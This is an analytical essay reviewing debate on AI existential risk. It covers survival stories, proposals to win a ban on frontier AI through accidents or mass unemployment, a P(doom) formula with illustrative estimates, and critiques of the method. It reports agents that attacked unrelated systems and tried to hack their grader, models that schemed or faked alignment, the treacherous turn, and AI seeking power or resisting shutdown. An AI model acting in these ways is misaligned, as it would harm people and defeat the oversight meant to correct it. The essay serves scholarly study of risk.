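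Counting only lives leads to a moral problem. Suppose the city has 100,000 inhabitants, or 1 in 80,000 of a world population of eight billion. Letting it burn would then be worthwhile if that raised humanity's chance of survival by slightly more than 1 in 80,000. Almost any accident would pass this test, so anyone who thinks letting the city burn would be wrong needs a moral limit on the calculation.

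Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who loosens safety rules in the expectation that only an accident will win support for a ban. This regulator intends the harm as a way to benefit others, and so seems to use the victims as a mere means. According to the doctrine of double effect, intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, so a regulator who loosened the same rules to promote economic growth wouldn't be using the victims this way. But that regulator wouldn't be pursuing a ban. Vredenburgh concludes that if officials respect the moral limit on using people as a mere means, survival by this route is largely a matter of luck.

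Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, share the moral objection and add practical ones. Companies can present a small accident as a glitch, and a nearly existential one may come too late. There may also be no warning shot, because an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to win and then turn on people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

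Cappelen and colleagues reply that accident leveraging starts after an accident has occurred, and that they support neither causing nor allowing accidents. They argue that people allow an accident, in the morally relevant sense, when they know they could have prevented it and others ordinarily expect them to give aid. Merely doing less than they could to prevent accidents doesn't count, because everyone does that.

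That answer works for campaigners who prepare for accidents they can't prevent. It works less well for the original paper's suggestion that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after the fact to licensing in advance, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. A regulator who chose liability for that reason would closely resemble Vredenburgh's regulator, and people expect regulators to prevent accidents.

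### A ban won by displaced workers

Sterri and Skjelbred would use unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly, many would lose their jobs before they could retrain, and some would see no point in retraining for work that AI might soon take too. Their anger could unite unions across borders, perhaps joined by small businesses also under threat. The movement would demand a global ban on frontier AI research to protect jobs, and the ban would incidentally protect humanity.

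The plan depends on automation happening quickly, because gradual automation gives people time to find other work, lets governments buy off discontent, and leaves workers blaming themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

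They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it less bad than leveraging accidents, because society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. They also warn that mass unemployment could give skilled people a motive to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power, or raise the risk of war. The plan might also fail if it became known, since workers would have little reason to trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

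Sterri and Skjelbred think the need for money makes dangerous AI less likely to arrive before automation causes unemployment. Investors want profits along the way, so companies have to sell products that automate work before they can afford to build the most dangerous systems. This is plausible as long as investors demand early returns, but they may be willing to fund years of research in the hope of much larger profits later.

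Cappelen and colleagues find the proposal interesting but have three doubts about it. First, they know of no good example of labour unrest that permanently banned automation in a whole field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. New Jersey does still forbid drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that they attribute to worries about automation. Second, a ban that European workers won might have no effect on the United States or China, and countries without a ban could expect faster growth. Third, rapid automation would bring the point of no return closer, because AI is harder to give up once an economy relies on it.

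What workers would want also differs from what survival requires. Workers object to losing their income and their place in society, so a generous settlement might satisfy them even if research continued. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on using AI would leave investors free to fund more powerful systems and wait. The movement would have to insist on stopping research that had not yet put anyone out of work.

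### The warning shots of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a partial test of the accident route. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

AI clearly caused the incident, but it was small. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and companies could treat much of the problem as fixable. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Cappelen and colleagues had predicted this temptation to remove the feature that caused the trouble and carry on.

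The American government responded on 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". The pact provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws.

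The pact is voluntary, and its signatories intend to keep building AI. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

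The incident did change the mind of at least one important figure, Amodei. In 2024 he saw no emergency, but in September 2026 he gave the incident and AI's growing ability to build its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he says slowing down doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

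In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more explicitly calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons are again the race and the temptation, and the incident removed neither. He does propose legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which goes well beyond the accord. He also welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report incidents to each other.

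Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of Amodei, whose company is winning. Karpf also insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. This matters for a ban too, because if governments can change the rewards, the payoffs that make each country race are not fixed.

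In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. A draft international agreement followed in November. Its drafters accept that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

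Both proposals predate the incidents of 2026, so they aren't evidence that accidents lead to bans. Both would lift the ban once superintelligence could be made safe. If that took a few decades, the result would be a long pause followed by an alignment story. They would produce a cultural plateau only if superintelligence could never be made safe and governments kept the ban anyway.

The measures that companies and governments adopted in 2026 could help or hinder a later ban. A treaty would need inspectors who understood AI laboratories from the inside, and embedded evaluators are gaining that experience now. But if the evaluators and the new controls prevent the next serious accident, they will also prevent the alarm that might have led to a treaty, as the safety technology does in the Crucial Scenario.

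## How likely a plateau is beside alignment and oversight

If neither scientific barriers nor a ban prevents dangerous AI, humanity's survival depends on alignment or oversight. The less likely these are to succeed, the more humanity needs a plateau. Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful about both alignment and oversight.

Their case against alignment begins with the fact that companies hope to sell AI workers. A good worker promotes its employer's interests over long periods, and employers already compete, often where one side's gain is another's loss. Developers will therefore build systems that pursue some people's interests against other people's.

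AI would also compete with people for resources and control, whatever its final goals. Computation uses large amounts of physical resources, and a system that people can switch off or retrain may never achieve its goals. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both argue that some means, above all power, are useful for almost any end. Bostrom calls this general idea instrumental convergence.

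An AI indifferent to people might leave them alone, but it wouldn't satisfy its developers. If a laboratory built a brilliant system that flew off into space and harmed nobody, the laboratory would have nothing to sell and would go back to work on a system it could use.

The last challenge is that alignment techniques are weak. The paper singles out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. The method makes models easier to use, but doesn't ensure that they behave well in situations the training didn't cover.

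Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail. They tentatively conclude that the easiest techniques to adopt share almost all the same weaknesses, because they rely on the same training process. Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of combining safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

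Svarc defends alignment by arguing that conflict need not end in destruction, as with rival nation-states, and that wanting some power is different from wanting it whatever the consequences. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in power, and that people and superhuman AI would not be. They also cite recent experiments in which leading models schemed or pretended to be aligned. Svarc is right that they never show in their paper that conflict normally ends in destruction, but they claim only that alignment has a substantial chance of failing.

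### Why oversight has to be nearly perfect

Every safeguard in an oversight story can fail. A supervisor may miss a warning, a shutdown switch may not work, or a programmer may make a mistake in the monitoring code. Even tiny risks add up over a few thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years, oversight could have at most about a 1 in 28,000 chance of failing each year.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the usual arguments that AI would be hard to shut down strengthen the case for existential risk. But an off switch can fail even if the AI doesn't resist it. The paper also finds that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that making a system safe requires a large sacrifice, often in performance. A company racing its competitors may be unwilling to make that sacrifice.

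A defender of oversight can answer that AI will also improve safety research. If the risk of destruction were 5 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would decline so smoothly, because new capabilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards against them. If this happened once a century, with a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity each time, humanity would have about a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty centuries. They also expect developers who have a perfectly safe system to give up a little control for a lot more power. So their case against oversight depends on the risk not falling quickly and permanently. That is plausible, but it is hard to establish for the next few decades, let alone for millennia.

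### What a plateau avoids

In either kind of plateau, people never face extremely powerful AI, so they don't need to align or control it. A technical plateau based on a law of nature would also avoid the slow build-up of risk, because nobody has to enforce a law of nature. But the barrier has to exist and be low enough to stop AI short of dangerous power, and as of late 2026 there is little evidence of one.

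A ban on dangerous AI faces some of the same challenges as alignment and oversight, although Cappelen and colleagues argue that it avoids them by stopping dangerous systems from being built. A ban depends on fallible people, such as inspectors and chip makers, and has to last for thousands of years. Inspectors could fail to keep up with better algorithms, just as safeguards could fail to keep up with new capabilities. A ban also has an enormous safety tax, meaning that it gives up a great deal of useful capability for safety. Dung and Mai point out that AI of the standard of 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, but that "let's only build 2010-level AI" isn't a viable proposal, because too many people would gain by building something better.

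A ban has one advantage over oversight because its failure is less final. No other safeguard remains if oversight fails. If a ban collapses, governments may restore it before anyone builds a dangerous system, and even if they don't, alignment or oversight may still succeed.

### From four stories to one number

Cappelen and colleagues' multiplication of the four layers' chances of failure gives the following formula, where *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* stand for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and ¬ means "not":

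P(doom) = P(¬*T*) × P(¬*C* | ¬*T*) × P(¬*A* | ¬*T*, ¬*C*) × P(¬*O* | ¬*T*, ¬*C*, ¬*A*)

The chance of survival by plateau is 1 minus the product of the first two factors. The paper gives five imaginary people's estimates for the four stories and the P(doom) that follows from them. The table below shows these figures and adds the chance of survival by plateau. Each story's figure is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

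| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Survival by plateau | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 6.25% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 33.5% | 47.88% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 28% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 65.61% |

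These profiles are illustrations, and the authors don't endorse any of them. They commit only to rejecting strong optimism and to a P(doom) of at least about 5 percent.

The moderate optimist's seemingly neutral estimates imply a 75 percent chance of a plateau, far more than either the alignment fan or the cultural plateau fan expects. Combining the alignment fan's estimates for the two plateaus with the moderate optimist's estimates for alignment and oversight gives a P(doom) of 18 percent. The cultural plateau fan thinks a plateau is more likely than the alignment fan does, but has a P(doom) more than twice as high, because this person sees little chance that alignment or oversight will save humanity.

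The authors support their 5 percent figure with a threshold calculation. If a plateau has an 80 percent chance, extremely powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving, and alignment and oversight together must succeed at least 75 percent of the time to keep P(doom) under 5 percent. For the cultural plateau fan, AI has a 66.5 percent chance of arriving, so the required success rate rises to about 92.5 percent, but this person expects alignment or oversight to succeed only 28 percent of the time. Even someone who gave a plateau a 50 percent chance would need a success rate of 90 percent. A plateau must therefore be very likely to greatly reduce how often alignment and oversight need to succeed.

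Three slips remain in the version that the journal published:

- Cappelen and colleagues describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 percent, and they put the resulting P(doom) between 24 and 81 percent. The range should start near 32 percent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.
- They write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That factor compares their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 percent, which differ by a factor of about 2.9.
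- The caption of their table multiplies the stories' chances of success, where it should multiply their chances of failure. Anyone who followed the caption would give the strong optimist a P(doom) of about 66 percent.

None of these changes the figures in the table or the authors' conclusion.

The authors add, in their reply to critics, that their estimates fit well with surveys of the industry. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the answers of 1,321 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 percent and whose mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The agreement is weak support, though, since a method that yields anything from 0.01 to 66 percent, depending on what one puts in, would fit almost any survey. (The language models in the title averaged 10.2 percent, but they learned from what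 people have written, so they are hardly an independent source.)

### Survival stories missing from the list

Under the formula, AI destroys humanity in every future where all four stories fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against this kind of step, arguing that failed oversight does not by itself explain how a permanent catastrophe would happen.

In a related objection, Dung argues that the formula overstates the chance of doom if it omits any way to survive, such as a world in which many superhuman systems keep one another in check. Its result is therefore only an upper bound. Adding a catch-all category for "other survival stories" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of futures that nobody has thought of.

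Dung would combine the method with traditional arguments for doom, which list ways AI could destroy humanity. Such a list may miss some, so it gives a lower bound on the risk rather than an upper one. Using both methods also provides a check, because if the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep the friend away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but a reason from outside it would be surprising. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people know a lot about parties and have never lived alongside superhuman AI. The first round of commentaries had already included one story missing from their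 list.

It is unclear how much that story helps. In the paper's simplest model, any superhuman system has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If only one such system exists, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, humanity survives with about half of the world's resources, which most people would prefer to a 50 percent chance of keeping everything. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the hostile ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the others. The aligned ones might also be weaker, because making them safe reduced their abilities.

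Dung's objection matters most for the paper's 5 percent estimate of P(doom), which it presents as a minimum. The paper's method gives an upper bound, so it can't establish a minimum unless the survival stories it leaves out are unlikely. If the moderate optimist gave a fifth story a chance of just over 20 percent, P(doom) would fall from 6.25 percent to below 5.

### Estimating what nobody understands

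Grossi argues that 6.25 percent is too low even for someone with no opinion about any of the stories. Such a person might give oversight a 50 percent chance, split equally between methods that use aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the methods that use aligned AI can't work, so oversight's chance falls to 25 percent and P(doom) rises to about 9.4 percent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but it is 50 percent.) If the person also includes methods that depend on a ban, P(doom) rises to about 10.4 percent, because the ban must have failed by then too.

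These figures depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the methods that don't use aligned AI were split into two kinds, say lie detectors and shutdown switches, the same reasoning would give 8.3 percent instead of 9.4. Grossi also assumes that no AI can help with oversight once alignment has failed, but people might still have weaker systems they could trust. The general warning about linked layers is still sound.

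Grossi's deeper objection is that nobody can put a number on unknown survival stories. Assuming a 50 percent chance that at least one of them comes true halves the moderate optimist's P(doom) to about 3.1 percent. But if there were four of them, each with a 50 percent chance, P(doom) would be 0.39 percent. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no reason to patent the laser, so it would be surprising if anyone could list all the ways AI might turn out.

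*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing a single probability with two measures, "belief" and "plausibility". Roughly, belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves the claim open. Someone might give doom a belief of 5 percent and a plausibility of 60 percent, and the wide gap would show how little anyone knows.

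Another response is that people have to decide what to do about AI anyway, and doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. Rough and contested probabilities are normal in such cases. Any particular P(doom) may still be inaccurate, but some decisions don't need an accurate one. If destruction meant extinction, even a 0.39 percent chance of it would amount to about 31 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, enough to justify a great deal of caution. Choosing between a ban and more alignment research is harder because it depends on how likely each survival story is.

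### What a pause or a failed ban leaves behind

A temporary pause could help alignment by slowing progress as well as by giving researchers more time, although it would not be a cultural plateau. Dung and Mai find that rapid or sudden jumps in capability could cause most of the techniques they examined to fail. For example, developers might use one generation of AI to supervise the training of the next, which could fail if the next generation were too far ahead. Slower progress would keep the gaps between generations smaller. This benefit belongs in the formula under alignment's chance of success, so also counting the pause as a partial plateau would count the benefit twice.

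A failed attempt at a ban can also do harm. Grossi imagines a warning shot that leads governments to cut off research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly through recursive self-improvement. By then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi sees a parallel in nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents arguably held back the development of safer reactors. He also suggests that the AI might learn from the historical record that people had tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that they were a threat. That seems a minor worry, since any AI that people could still switch off would have a similar reason to see them as a threat, even without the record.

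Sterri and Skjelbred see a different danger in a ban on using advanced AI that still allowed research. Companies would keep building stronger systems and, when the ban ended, release them all at once, without the gradual testing that comes from ordinary use.

Cappelen and colleagues note that for someone choosing a safety strategy, the relevant number may be P(doom) given that strategy. Suppose dangerous AI can be built, and alignment and oversight together have a 50 percent chance of success if nobody campaigns for a ban, so P(doom) is 50 percent. Now suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a lasting ban. If a failed campaign still slows development enough to raise the chance that alignment and oversight succeed to 60 percent, P(doom) falls to 36 percent. If a failed campaign instead holds back safety research and lowers that chance to 40 percent, P(doom) rises to 54 percent,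 which is worse than not campaigning at all.

The result depends largely on what the ban covers. A ban on all machine learning would also stop most alignment research, and if it collapsed after fifty years, few people would know how to control the systems that followed. A limit on training the largest models would let researchers keep studying existing ones, but companies could evade it more easily.
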